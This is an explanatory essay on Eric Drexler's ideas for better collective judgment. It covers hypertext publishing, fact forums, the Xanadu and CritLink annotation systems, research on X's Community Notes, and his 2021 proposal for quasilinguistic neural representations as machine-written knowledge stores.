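# Eric Drexler's proposals for better collective judgment, from hypertext publishing to large knowledge models

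## Drexler's case for hypertext publishing, 1986 to 1991

K. Eric Drexler is an American engineer best known for *Engines of Creation* (1986), which brought the word "nanotechnology" to a wide public. For four decades he has also worked, on and off, on collective judgment, or how well a society or group tells sound ideas from unsound ones. He holds that societies do this badly, partly because of the media in which people publish and read, which engineers can change. His first proposal was a public network of linked texts in which readers of a claim could easily find criticism of it. Others later built systems that tried out parts of the idea. In 2021, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler wrote a report on ways to store knowledge so that neural networks can read it. In 2025, in his Substack newsletter, he proposed "large knowledge models", stores of machine-synthesised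 knowledge that record their sources.

Drexler's first proposal grew out of hypertext, which is text with links between its parts that a reader can follow on a screen. Ted Nelson, an American writer and designer, was publishing papers on the subject by 1965, and the computer scientist Andries van Dam, in his *Hypertext '87 Keynote Address*, credited him with coining the word. Vannevar Bush had described a forerunner in 1945, the "memex", a desk full of microfilm on which a user could record relationships between pages, but nobody built it. By the mid-1980s a group in San Jose, California, was developing Xanadu, a hypertext system that followed Nelson's ideas. Drexler had examined the group's proprietary data structures and become convinced that powerful hypertext was possible. Tim Berners-Lee did not write the first proposal for the World Wide Web until March 1989.

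Drexler made the case in chapter 14 of *Engines*, "The Network of Knowledge", directly after a chapter on public procedures for settling technical disputes. He then wrote a longer paper, "Hypertext Publishing and the Evolution of Knowledge", and submitted it to the Hypertext '87 conference. An edited version appeared in the journal *Social Intelligence* in 1991 (volume 1, number 2, pages 87 to 120, according to Xanadu Australia's 1994 *Xanadu Bibliography*). Drexler used "hypertext publishing" to mean a public medium in which anyone can publish both texts and links to other people's texts. Marc Stiegler (1989), in *Xanadu*, defined it more technically as making a document widely available in an "open" hypertext system, one that many people can read and write at the same time.

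### Why print selects ideas badly

*Engines* is mostly about technologies that did not yet exist, which is why Drexler was interested in judgment. He expected molecular manufacturing and advanced AI to arrive, thought competition made it nearly impossible to stop them, and concluded that people could speed up foresight instead. He listed disputes that he expected to matter, including whether a given self-copying machine is safe and whether people can trust a given AI system. He argued that voters could not settle such questions unaided, and cited a US National Science Foundation survey in which 85 percent of American adults said that most citizens lack the knowledge to choose which technologies to develop. He also did not want to leave the matter to officials and their experts, because he distrusted their incentives. In his example, a drug regulator draws more criticism for one death caused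 by a new drug than for a thousand deaths caused by the lack of a new drug.

Drexler's diagnosis rests on an analogy with biological evolution. Ideas vary because people invent new ones and misunderstand old ones. They spread because people teach and imitate, and some die out because people do not believe or repeat everything they hear. Drexler adopted the biologist Richard Dawkins's word "memes" for ideas considered as things that copy themselves. The philosopher Karl Popper had earlier described the growth of science in similar terms, with bold conjectures supplying variety and criticism eliminating some of them.

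An idea can spread for reasons unrelated to its truth. Drexler compared some memes to viruses, which multiply without benefiting their host, and gave the example of a belief in martyrdom that spreads through the deaths of its believers. A reader can therefore infer little from an idea's survival without knowing what it had to survive. If the main test is catching people's attention, catchy ideas will do well. Drexler wanted the main test to be informed criticism, and he thought the medium of publication largely determines whether it can be.

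By this standard, the media of the 1980s did poorly. According to Tom Breeden's summary of the 1991 paper, which quotes from it, Drexler found radio and television "poorly suited for critical discussion" because audiences cannot easily file, index or retrieve a broadcast, and critics have trouble correcting a false one. Paper did better because it was fairly open and inexpensive and could carry complex ideas, but it had "sluggish distribution and awkward access", and a published evaluation of a bad idea could take up to a year to appear.

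Drexler objected to paper publishing partly because it was slow, but more because it did not lead readers from an article to later criticism of it. Suppose an article contains an error and a critic publishes a decisive refutation two years later in a different journal. The refutation cites the article, so anyone who starts from the refutation can find the error. A reader who starts from the article finds no reference to the refutation, because the article was printed first. *Engines* calls the refutation "just another publication, another scrap of paper". Citation indexes, which list the later works that cite a given one, did exist, but Drexler pointed out that only research libraries had them, they covered limited topics, and they ran months out of date. He therefore thought print handled the invention and spread of ideas fairly well but their testing clumsily.

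Drexler's argument rests on the structure of the medium, and for print in 1986 it seems correct as far as it goes. He identifies a step at which criticism gets lost, but he does not measure how many errors survive for that reason, rather than because readers saw the refutation and were unmoved or because no one wrote one. Better links would help readers find criticism but would do much less about the other two causes.

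### What the medium had to do

The remedy follows from the diagnosis, and the requirements below combine the 1986 chapter with the list that Breeden gives from the 1991 paper.

- A link must be able to point to a particular passage and not only to a whole document. This is a fine-grained link. Breeden reports that the paper asked for comment and critique down to the level of the sentence.
- Readers must be able to find and follow a link from both ends, so that a text leads to its critics as well as to its sources. This is a two-way link.
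- A critic must be able to attach a link without the author's permission, which means that the system has to keep the link somewhere other than in the author's document. This is an extrinsic link. In the Xanadu design, as Drexler described it, the central machines held links as well as documents, and a reader could follow one that the author "or someone else" had added.
- Anyone must be able to publish. Writers pay a small fee for storage, and the system pays them royalties automatically when readers use their material.
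- Earlier versions must stay available. An author who changes position can revise the text and label the old version "retracted", but neither the author nor a government can erase it. The system keeps the cost down by storing only the parts that changed.
- Readers must be able to choose which links and comments they see, by setting a rule. Such a rule is a filter.

Drexler expected some side benefits from these features. Readers could check a startling quotation against the original passage, which would protect authors from misquotation and, he thought, make them bolder. Rival camps could lay out their worldviews in parallel and answer each other point by point. Reporters could link a news story to its background, and the people in the story could attach their own comments.

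Hypertext publishing still faced unsolved engineering and legal problems. In *Toward Hypertext Publishing*, Robin Hanson (1988) wrote that a system holding perhaps billions of public writings would have to solve problems of very wide database distribution, royalties, freedom of speech and privacy all at once, and he offered an abstract design called LinkText for others to criticise. The economics also rested on guesses that proved wrong. On the blog *Are We Smarter Yet?* (2006), a former member of the Xanadu project recalled arguing there, between 1989 and 1992, that search engines were impossible because each would need disk space proportional to everyone else's combined. They had also argued that fraudulent clicks and ad-blocking software ruled out advertising revenue, and they regretted having convinced many colleagues on both points. People who held those views would have seen links as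 nearly the only way to find documents and royalties as nearly the only way to pay for them.

Drexler expected an open hypertext network to accumulate great stores of knowledge and "even greater heaps of utter garbage", including old news, advertising, ranting and lies. He rejected a central editorial committee because it would destroy the openness he wanted. Instead, he proposed leaving everything in the system and letting readers filter what they saw. A cautious reader could choose to see only documents from established publishers, and would be no worse off than with print while gaining faster delivery and better indexes. A more adventurous reader could follow recommendations from anyone they respected. Royalties would reward people who compiled guides to the literature, and Drexler expected guides to the guides as well. According to Miller (1994), in *The Open Society and Its Media*, the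 Xanadu programmers got a form of reputation-based filtering running.

Filtering answers the worry about rubbish well enough, but it fits less well with the rest of Drexler's case. A reader who admits only established publishers also shuts out the unknown critic with a good objection, and letting that critic be heard was the reason for open publishing and extrinsic links. Filtering by personal trust has a related weakness, because a person who respects only allies will mostly see what allies recommend. Drexler counted it as a benefit that readers would discover people who shared their interests and concerns, and this probably does help build communities. But selecting ideas by criticism depends heavily on whether readers choose filters that let unwelcome criticism through, and no feature on the list gives them a reason to.

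### Seeing what is missing

Drexler considered a new ability to see absences perhaps the most important benefit of hypertext publishing, ahead of faster access, though also the least vivid. A reader of a complicated technical proposal wants to know whether it has a fatal flaw. In print, a reader who knows of no objection has learned very little, because brief critical comments are hard to publish and hard to find. If objections were easy to attach and always visible at the passage they concern, a much-read argument with no good objection attached would probably be one in which nobody had found a flaw.

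Drexler thought that people's inability to see what is missing also affects what they choose to write. Someone with an idea that seems obvious may assume it is already in print and drop it. A medium that made existing work easy to find would also show people where the gaps were, and so encourage them to fill those gaps. He thought this inability causes paralysis as well as error, because people who cannot tell where the holes are will fear them everywhere, including in sound proposals.

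Drexler's central intuition is that finding no objection to an argument is close to worthless as evidence of its soundness in print, but strong evidence in hypertext. A calculation with purely illustrative figures supports this. Suppose a reader gives an argument even odds of being sound, and assume for simplicity that sound arguments never attract a good objection. Let *d* be the chance that a flawed argument carries an objection that this reader will see. If the reader looks and finds none, the probability that the argument is sound becomes 1/(2 − *d*). If *d* is 10 percent, as it might be in print, the reader's confidence rises from 50 to about 53 percent. If *d* is 90 percent, it rises to about 91 percent.

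A flaw produces a visible objection only if a competent person reads the argument, notices the flaw and writes it up, and the reader's filter lets the objection through. Hypertext makes objections easier to write and find, but it does not supply competent critics. If only half of all flawed arguments ever get a capable and motivated critic, *d* cannot exceed 50 percent, and the absence of objections cannot raise the reader's confidence above about 67 percent, however good the links are. Drexler wrote that readers would scrutinise *important* arguments, and for those the claim is plausible. For documents that few people read, an empty margin would mean about as little as it does on paper, and a reader who had learned to take empty margins as a good sign might be worse off than before.

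### Fact forums

Open debate in hypertext would produce a large body of linked arguments, and legislators and citizens would still need to know what it had established. Drexler's second proposal, the fact forum, was meant to meet that need. Chapter 13 of *Engines* describes it as a refereed public procedure in which opposing advocates and a technical panel state what is known and unknown about a disputed question.

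The idea of the fact forum came from Arthur Kantrowitz, a member of the US National Academy of Sciences who had worked on high-power lasers and medical technology. In the early 1960s, Kantrowitz had argued that NASA should reach the Moon by launching several smaller rockets and assembling the vehicle in Earth orbit. He estimated that this might cost a tenth as much as the plan to use a giant rocket. By Drexler's account, no one answered the arguments, and the report stayed in a White House safe. Kantrowitz proposed a "board of technical inquiry" to give such disputes a public hearing. Journalists renamed it the "science court", and Drexler preferred "fact forum" for versions without government backing.

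Drexler defended the idea through legal history. Medieval Europeans settled questions of guilt by combat, by having neighbours swear to a person's honesty, or by secret councils. Drexler thought all three methods survived in how modern societies settle technical questions, as fights in the press, lists of experts who swear to a conclusion, and closed committees. Courts had moved on to due process, which requires specific charges, a hearing for both sides, cross-examination, openness to the public, an impartial jury and a judge to enforce the rules. Scientific journals already had a slow form of due process, but they served the needs of science and tended to neglect scientifically uninteresting questions that mattered for policy.

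A sponsor such as a university would convene a forum on one issue, and a committee like a journal's editorial group would nominate a referee and panellists. Each side could reject panellists who seem biased. Experts already involved in the dispute could not serve, so the panel would come from neighbouring fields. Each side would then list what it considers the key facts in order of importance, and discussion would begin at the top of the lists. The referee would use argument, cross-examination and negotiation to seek wording that both sides will accept. Where they cannot agree, the panel would write an opinion on what seems to be known and what remains uncertain. The published result would contain the background arguments, the agreed statements and the panel's opinions, but no policy recommendations.

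To separate facts from values, Drexler borrowed a test from Popper, under which a statement is factual, whether true or false, if some observation or experiment could in principle disprove it. Public issues often have more than two sides, but Drexler argued that a two-sided format could still handle them because they tend to break down into questions about numbers, such as the probability of a reactor meltdown, and a number can only be higher or lower than somebody claims.

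Kantrowitz had tried the procedure at the University of California at Berkeley, on the Love Canal chemical dump in New York State. The geneticist Beverly Paigen and the biochemist William Havender, who disagreed in public about birth defects and genetic hazards at the site, served as advocates, with graduate students as the panel. They met over several weeks, mostly to work out where they agreed and differed, and finished with public cross-examination. The advocates and panel endorsed eleven statements of fact and clarified what was still in dispute. Kantrowitz and a colleague, Roger Masters, called the results encouraging. Two later procedures on missile defence produced dozens of agreed statements, including that such defences could work without error-free programming and that no one had publicly presented a system that was both affordable and able to survive attack.

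That last pair is the more telling result, because each statement is awkward for one of the two camps and both camps signed. This suggests that the procedure can get committed opponents to concede points, which seldom happens in ordinary public debate. But the evidence is thin. It comes largely from the method's inventor, there was no comparison with what a conventional committee would have written, and counting agreed statements doesn't show whether they were correct or changed any decision.

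It was also hard to get people to take part. Gerald Ford, Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan all endorsed a science court as presidential candidates, but none of them set one up in office, although a task force under Ford worked out a detailed procedure. The Department of Energy did use a similar process to compare fusion-power proposals, and declared it efficient and useful. Drexler argued that both sides of a dispute should accept an impartial hearing because both usually expect to win, and that a side that refused would look as if it had something to hide. The record fits better with his remark that interest groups were not rushing to test their claims, which he explained by saying that powerful groups could easily imagine how due process would inconvenience them.

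Other critics feared that an official panel would declare the Earth flat and then ignore contrary evidence. Drexler answered that panels could say plainly when the evidence was weak, that anyone could reopen a question when new evidence arrived, and that many competing sponsors would be safer than one central agency. He also expected hypertext to help, because formal forums are slow and can deal with only a fraction of the disputed facts, while a hypertext debate is open to all sides at all hours. He imagined holding the forums inside the hypertext system, where they would draw arguments from the open debate and distil it into a short, tentative statement of the key facts.

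### Speed, and the road to a world library

In the 1986 book, Drexler made one quantitative estimate of what hypertext would do. He wrote that following a reference in a library took a few hundred seconds with luck, or days if the volume was missing, and that hypertext would cut this to about one second. He compared this to the printing press, which he estimated had cut the labour of producing text several hundredfold, and said hypertext would do the same for the labour of finding it.

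A reader checking 20 references at 300 seconds each would need 100 minutes to fetch them in a library, but only 20 seconds on screen. Someone who would never spend 100 minutes on this may well spend 20 seconds, so faster retrieval could lead people to check more references. Reading still takes as long as before, however. At five minutes per passage, the whole task falls from 200 minutes to a little over 100, making it about twice as fast rather than several hundred times. Refutations, supporting sources and nonsense also all appear equally quickly, and someone who follows only links that suit their views will become surer of a mistake, faster. Showing that the medium improves judgment would require comparing what people believe, with and without it, against answers that later proved right. Drexler's figure is a forecast of retrieval time, and he offered no such test of judgment.

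Drexler thought a world library might not mature before the AI and nanotechnology breakthroughs it was supposed to help people handle, so small systems had to be useful from the start. He expected early users to pay several dollars an hour to dial in from home computers, and costs to fall far enough for a mass market within ten years. He also expected companies and research groups to adopt hypertext for their own purposes. He noted that some books had changed societies even though fewer than one person in a thousand read them. Ideas refined by a few hypertext users, he argued, could likewise reach everyone else through newspapers and television.

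The mass market came roughly on schedule, in the form of the Web. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) called the Web a hypertext publishing system that had reshaped society but still lacked the feature he had described as crucial, since readers of a controversial document "can't easily see the best-rated criticisms". Critics therefore could not respond where it would matter most, and the Web amplified knowledge and nonsense almost equally. This is because a Web link sits inside its creator's page and leads only outward, so whoever writes a mistaken page decides whether its readers will find a link to the refutation there.

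## Xanadu, CritSuite and other attempts to attach criticism to texts

By 1994 the Xanadu group had a working server on which the writer of a mistaken page had no such control. The programmer Mark Miller and three colleagues described the server, covering only features that already ran. Miller had rejoined the project in 1988, largely out of fear of nanotechnology's dangers, and at the time saw better media for public debate as the only hope of surviving such technologies. By 1994 Miller no longer thought it was the only hope.

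### How the Xanadu server kept criticism attached

Xanadu kept all text in one shared pool and treated each document as a list of pieces from that pool. If three documents quoted the same paragraph, the pool held the paragraph once and all three lists pointed to it. The group called this "transclusion". A link was a separate object that pointed to stretches of text in the pool, whichever documents they appeared in. A criticism attached to a paragraph in one document was therefore visible wherever that paragraph appeared, even in documents older than the criticism. Miller argued that without this, every revision and quotation would lose the criticism, and bad ideas would escape selection simply by being edited.

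Nelson (1999), in *Xanalogical Structure, Needed Now More than Ever*, gave an example based on an older version of the design. Adam publishes a text of 300 characters, which get the permanent addresses 1 to 300. Barker publishes a reply and links part of it to Adam's characters 101 to 200. Adam then inserts 67 new characters. These get new addresses while the old characters keep theirs, so Barker's link still points to the right words. Next Adam deletes characters 101 to 166, and the reply stays linked to the remaining 34. If Adam deleted all 100, a reader could still find the reply attached to an earlier version.

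The system could track characters, though, but not claims. If Adam rewords the disputed passage, the new characters have new addresses and no criticism attached, even though the mistake is the same. The same thing happens when another author repeats the claim without quoting it. An author could therefore shed critics by paraphrasing, although the old version and its criticism would stay on the public record.

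Readers could also place a "link detector" on a document, which alerted them whenever anyone attached something new to it. Authors could learn of objections this way, and bystanders could follow a dispute without rechecking the page. Miller regarded email as a special case, in which a mailbox is a place where other people attach messages and the owner keeps a detector. A companion "revision detector" reported new versions. Miller's colleagues illustrated both with a tongue-in-cheek story about a widget manufacturer, where a colleague twice forgets to telephone about a change. A link detector alerts an engineer when the marketing department attaches a new requirement to the technical plan, and a revision detector alerts the budget officer when the engineer changes the plan.

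Miller expected rubbish to pile up on the most important documents, where readers most need good commentary, and asked readers to imagine how many links would point at the First Amendment. To deal with this, the server let any reader endorse a link as worth reading, but not under someone else's name. Other readers could ask to see only the links that particular people or publishers had endorsed, or only links of a certain type. Miller compared endorsers to film reviewers, who build different reputations with different audiences.

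### One-way citation and rival schools

Miller also argued that one-way links harm even readers who try to be fair. Suppose a discipline has two rival schools, and a conscientious student in one wants to understand the other's views. The student follows citations from the home school's criticisms of its rival, which lead to the passages that the home school has criticised most effectively. The more of these the student follows, the weaker the other side looks. The student doesn't find the rival school's best attacks on the home school, because no citation leads to them. Miller called it a "terrible irony" that honest attempts at debate would speed up the division. With two-way links, the student could go straight from an admired paper to the strongest objections to it.

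Miller seems right about what a student is likely to come across, but gave no data from any discipline. The argument also depends on the student wanting to see the objections. Academic schools presumably also divide over training, methods and jobs, which two-way links would do little to change.

The public never got to use the server. In 1994 it still had bugs, some of which hurt its performance, and its user interface was good enough only to prove that the server was real. The group was looking for investors to finish both. It planned its first product for small and medium-sized workgroups inside companies. That version could not connect one server to another, so even a finished product would at first have been a private tool. Nelson conceded in 1999 that the project "has had difficulty delivering product". In August of that year the older code came out under an open-source licence, with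 a basic viewer by the programmer Ka-Ping Yee. By then Yee had spent at least two years on a different approach, adding Xanadu's kind of link to the existing Web.

### CritLink and its companions

Yee wrote CritLink for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology. In *Foresight web enhancement*, a talk at Stanford University, Tanya Jones (2000) said that the aim was to realise key parts of the hypertext vision of Nelson, Drexler and Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing. CritLink therefore descends directly from Drexler's proposal. In a message to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, Yee (1999) dated the public service and its source code to July 1997.

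CritLink acted as a "mediator" between readers and web pages. A reader typed crit.org in front of a page's address. The CritLink server fetched the page, searched its own database for links pointing to it, and inserted a small coloured triangle at each passage that someone had commented on. It sent the marked-up copy to the reader's browser, so the reader did not need to install anything. The triangle's colour showed whether the link was a comment, query, support or issue (an objection). Each comment was itself a web page, which could be hosted on any site and receive comments of its own.

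Unlike Xanadu, CritLink had no control over the pages it annotated and could not give their characters permanent addresses. Yee explained in a second message that it found the right spot by comparing words, so it often worked even when a page had changed. If the words were gone, the comment moved to the bottom of the page. In Jones's example, a reader points out a spelling mistake, the author corrects it, and the comment stays as a record of the mistake.

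The Foresight Institute credits two companion programs to Terry Stanley and Peter McCluskey. Stanley's CritMap drew a chart of a page with incoming links on one side and outgoing links on the other. McCluskey's CritMail turned email archives into web pages in which each quoted passage linked back to the message it came from.

Jones described two main uses. After a conference on nanotechnology policy, Neil Jacobstein drafted a document, and the team marked it up in CritLink until everyone could agree on the text, then published it for comment by the wider community. The second use was to criticize an article on nanotechnology that *Scientific American* had printed in April 1996. Many people objected to the article, including some of those it quoted, and Foresight's supporters annotated it at length. Jones said that this helped the community find out which points about nanotechnology its members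 agreed on. By 2000 Jones could no longer find the article on the magazine's website and guessed that the debate was the reason.

The annotated article also exposed CritLink's main practical fault. When half a dozen people commented on one paragraph, the triangles stretched across the screen and readers had trouble finding the place they wanted. Jones concluded that the tool worked well only in limited situations, and best on single documents. This is a serious problem for Drexler's purposes, because a passage that draws six comments is probably one where criticism matters. Readers could see from the colours what kind of comment each triangle held, but not whether the comment was any good. Xanadu's endorsements were meant to help readers judge that.

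In other discussions, new comments were easy to miss. A user who wrote *Improving the Extropians list*, a message to a futurist mailing list, found that comments arrived slowly and that it was hard to tell when and where someone had made a new point. CritLink could email a user when a page received a comment, but it sent no automatic alert when somebody answered that comment, so a debate could continue without its participants noticing.

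CritLink also showed criticism only to people who reached a page through crit.org. Everyone else saw the original, without triangles. The readers who most needed a refutation were those who didn't know one existed, and they were the least likely to use crit.org. The server could not list all of a page's critics either, because it recorded only links on pages that somebody had already viewed through it.

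In 2006, the blogger behind *Are We Smarter Yet?* passed on a list of links by an unnamed person, who called CritLink "technically successful" but "ultimately socially unsuccessful". This person thought it had too few lasting users for anyone to bother maintaining it, and blamed this on ease of use. The blogger, a former Xanadu member, also gave no name. Miller fits that description, but so do other members of the team.

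Others tried similar designs. Third Voice, a commercial service, required readers to install a browser plug-in and soon closed. Harvard's *Annotation Engine*, inspired by CritLink, served both teachers who wanted to mark up readings and a project for public comment on legal drafts. *Annotea* (Kahan, Koivunen and colleagues, 2001) described a World Wide Web Consortium system that stored annotations on separate servers. All of these solved the technical problem of attaching comments without the author's permission, but CritLink's history suggests that getting ordinary readers to look at the comments was harder.

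### What the Web delivered

The Web meanwhile delivered the fast access, effective search and cheap, open publishing that Drexler had forecast in 1986, but it did not provide two-way links or show criticism at the passage it addressed. Nelson complained in 1999 of "fragile ever-breaking one-way links" and the lack of support for multiple versions. Miller noted that a Web link also could not point to a passage inside a page unless somebody had first placed a marker there.

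Technology was only part of the obstacle. *Surfing the Web Backwards* proposed letting readers browse links in reverse, and noted that search engines already had a reasonably good database of which pages linked to which. It predicted that commentary and criticism would become more plentiful and more effective if browsers used that database. But a site's owner has little reason to show visitors a list of critics, so the feature would have had to come from browser makers or from a service outside the site.

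Search makes up for some of this. A reader who doubts a claim can type it into a search engine and often find a rebuttal within seconds, which no reader of print could do. But Drexler wanted to reach readers who had no doubts, and they need to see criticism next to the claim because they wouldn't think to search for it.

### Community Notes

The best measurements of what happens when criticism is attached to a text come from Community Notes, a system on the social network X that shows user-written corrections beneath posts. Twitter, as X was then called, launched it in January 2021 as Birdwatch. It does not descend from Drexler's work, but it has several of the features on his list, since volunteers attach notes without the author's permission and every reader of the post sees a note once the system accepts it. Meta has since introduced a similar system, and YouTube and TikTok are testing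 their own.

Community Notes differs most from Drexler's design in using one filter for everybody instead of letting each reader choose. Other volunteers rate each note, and the system uses their past ratings to place them along a spectrum of opinion. It displays a note only if enough people from opposing parts of the spectrum rate it helpful. The pilot selected the note with the most helpful ratings, and volunteers tended to favour notes by people who shared their politics. The new rule stops readers from screening out everyone but their allies, but it also prevents most criticism from being displayed.

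*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) examined the first four years of public Community Notes data, which contain 1.6 million notes on about a million posts. Only 8.3 percent of the notes ever appeared in public, and only 13.55 percent of the posts with a proposed note ever displayed one. The notes that did appear took an average of 26 hours to do so. Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot attracted the most notes, 90, none of which appeared.

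Most of the hidden notes had received too few ratings for a verdict. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers the seven months to March 2026, when X was also letting AI accounts submit notes for human volunteers to rate. The system displayed 8.9 percent of human-written notes and 18.0 percent of AI-written ones. Among human-written notes that received enough ratings for a verdict, 68.5 percent succeeded. Each displayed human note took 908 ratings. Drexler worried that criticism was hard to publish and find, but on X people write plenty of it, and it gets too little attention from raters who disagree with one another.

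In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts, of which 16.9 percent received a public note. They compared each of these posts with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of posts without notes that had been spreading in the same way. Reposts fell by 46.1 percent once a note appeared, but by only 11.6 percent over a post's whole life, because most of the reposting had already happened. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) used a different method on 237,677 posts and found a larger average reduction of 62.0 percent, but they also warned that notes may come too late for the most viral stage. The size of the effect is uncertain, but in both studies a visible note substantially slowed a post's spread.

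Notes also lead authors to withdraw posts. According to the University of Rochester, authors were 32 percent more likely to delete a post with a public note than one whose notes had stayed private. Drexler proposed labelled retractions, but deleting a post on X removes the criticism along with the claim.

Community Notes' coverage is poor where opinion is most divided. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 percent of the false election claims that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. This figure allows a rough check on Drexler's hope that readers could learn from the absence of objections. If *d*, the chance that a false claim carries a visible objection, is about 7 percent, a reader who starts out 50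 percent confident in an election claim and finds no note should become only about 52 percent confident that it is true, which is no better than the illustrative figure for print.

None of these figures measures judgment. People may decline to repost a claim because the note embarrasses them, while still believing it. People who post misleading claims, at least, do not seem to learn much from being corrected. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared and compared them with similar accounts whose notes had stayed hidden. It found no overall change in how much the corrected users posted or in how much of it was misleading. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts then posted 10.2 percent more than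 the comparison group.

The evidence on readers is somewhat better. The same paper cites experiments in which contextual notes helped people identify misleading content, which is closer to Drexler's aim than any count of reposts. However, these results concern individual posts and do not show that people form sounder views on the larger question. A field experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election gives some reason for doubt. AdNews' *Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026) reports that researchers showed more than 15,000 users about 70 percent less material from untrustworthy sources for three months and found no measurable effect on belief in false claims. That held even for the users who had previously seen the most of it, although Scientific Inquirer's *Cutting Facebook and Instagram Users’ Exposure to Dubious Sources by 70%* (2026)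 notes that a small minority of users accounted for most of the exposure. The experiment removed dubious material rather than adding criticism, so it does not test Drexler's idea, but it does mean that a large fall in the spread of falsehoods can leave people's beliefs unchanged.

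## Quasilinguistic neural representations, 2021

In all of these systems, people had to notice that one text contradicted another, write an objection and attach it. On X, many other volunteers then had to rate the objection. In 2021 Drexler proposed a literature in which machines would do much of this work. He described it in a 175-page report for the Future of Humanity Institute, *QNRs* (2021), and in a two-page prospectus, *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021). Early in 2022 he added *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend.

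### Why machines should write

Human knowledge accumulates because people write down what they have worked out, and others read it, check it and add to it. Drexler argued that to match intellectually competent people, machines would likewise need both to learn by reading and to "write things worth retaining as contributions to collective knowledge". By this standard, the language models of 2021 were not fully literate. They had learned from enormous amounts of text and wrote fluently, but their output was not trustworthy enough to keep and build on.

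These models also stored what they learned in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, had 175 billion of them. Because skills and facts share the same parameters, a wrong fact is hard to correct. Large models had memorised telephone numbers and the first 824 digits of pi, and Drexler found it implausible that adjusting a trillion parameters was the best way to store the 824th digit. He expected designers to keep common sense and often-used skills in the network and move detailed knowledge to an external store.

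The simplest such store would hold ordinary text. Drexler thought natural language a poor medium for neural networks, and in the abstract of *QNRs* he blamed its "impoverished syntax and nondifferentiable vocabularies". The complaint about vocabulary is that engineers train these networks by changing their numbers in many tiny steps, each in a direction that reduces the error, and words can't be changed in tiny steps. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "warm" to "hot". The complaint about syntax is that speech produces one sound after another, so a sentence is a single line of words and the reader has to work out how they connect. For example, "The nurse told the doctor that she had misread the chart" leaves open who misread it, which a diagram could show with an arrow.

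### Graphs of embeddings

Drexler proposed using embeddings in place of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a meaning, and similar meanings have similar numbers. With just two numbers each, "cat" might be (0.9, 0.2), "kitten" (0.8, 0.2) and "lorry" (0.1, 0.9), and a program could calculate that the first two are close together and the third is far away. Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of numbers. A neural network learns them during training, and people usually can't interpret a single number. Embeddings can also represent things that are hard to describe in words. Drexler gave the example of differences between faces, which roughly a hundred numbers can capture.

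A quasilinguistic neural representation, or QNR, is a graph used as a machine counterpart of sentences, with nodes serving as words and the links between them as grammar. It consists of a set of nodes *V*, a set of directed links *E*, and a function that assigns a vector *x*(*v*), called an embedding, to each node *v*. Where useful, a second function assigns embeddings to the links, so that a link can express a relationship such as "caused" or "contradicts".

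A QNR of the sentence about the chart would link the misreading to one person, either the nurse or the doctor. This would remove the ambiguity, but the program that translated the sentence would first have to guess which one. Other QNRs would look nothing like sentences. Drexler gave the example of the network of protein interactions in a yeast cell, where each node could carry an embedding of a protein. He expected training to shape these representations, whereas people had designed the symbols in older AI systems by hand.

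Drexler argues that QNRs can be "strictly more expressive than natural language". If every word had its own vector, vectors could express whatever words can, and many vectors would remain unused. Graphs can likewise express whatever syntax can, because the grammar of any sentence can be drawn as a graph, and many other graphs match no sentence.

The argument is valid but doesn't establish much. By the same reasoning, a photograph is more expressive than a typed page, since it can show any typed page and also a sunset. People still keep documents as text because text is easier to search and edit. The proposal needs the stronger claim that QNRs would "strongly outperform natural languages" in practice. Drexler distinguished the two claims and wrote that the stronger one needed a much wider discussion. His case for it rests on the promise of existing components, not on a working system that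 had been compared with a store of plain text.

### From text to a store and back

The process would start by training one network to encode a passage as a QNR and a second to reproduce the passage, or translate it into another language, from the QNR alone. If the QNR loses some of the meaning, the output will be wrong, and training can correct the encoder. To show that this could work on the scale of the internet, Drexler noted that GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion words, while Google's translation service handled more than 30 trillion words a year, a hundred times as many. Reading nearly everything therefore looked feasible if encoding a passage takes about as much computation as translating it.

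The system would then save space by keeping a standard list of embeddings and storing only each one's position in the list. For example, an embedding of 100 numbers at four bytes each takes up 400 bytes, but a three-byte code can identify any of 16.8 million standard embeddings. The drawback is that a standard list is again a fixed vocabulary, though a far larger one than any human language has.

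The system would find related items by similarity search, which turns a query into an embedding and looks for the stored embeddings nearest to it. Similarity search already worked in 2021. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao recommended products by searching about a billion items, each with an embedding of 160 numbers. RETRO, a language model from the AI company DeepMind, looked up passages in a huge store of text within about 10 milliseconds and performed comparably to GPT-3 with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. RETRO is good evidence for storing information outside the model, but not for graphs in particular, because its store held ordinary text. Drexler wanted explicit links because similarity search finds things that are alike, and the parts of a statement, such as a nurse and a chart, usually are not.

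After finding related items, the system would compare them, correct or combine them, and save the result. People could read a natural-language translation of it, though Drexler acknowledged that the translation would lose some of the content.

### Merging two findings

Comparing and combining is the step that matters most for judgment. Drexler based it on unification, a standard operation in logic and programming. Unification takes two partial descriptions and looks for the most general description that fits both. If one record has "drug A, adults, effect unknown" and another has "drug A, patients unknown, lowers blood pressure", unification gives "drug A, adults, lowers blood pressure". The opposite operation, generalisation, keeps only what the two have in common.

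In *Lattice Operations on Terms over Similar Signatures*, Aït-Kaci and Pasi (2017) define unification and generalisation through an ordering of descriptions. A description *s* ranks below a description *t* if filling in blanks in *t* produces *s*. Unification finds the greatest lower bound of two descriptions, and generalisation finds their least upper bound. Exact unification fails if two filled-in entries differ, even if they are "hypertension" and "high blood pressure". Aït-Kaci and Pasi extended both operations to tolerate mismatches between symbols treated as similar.

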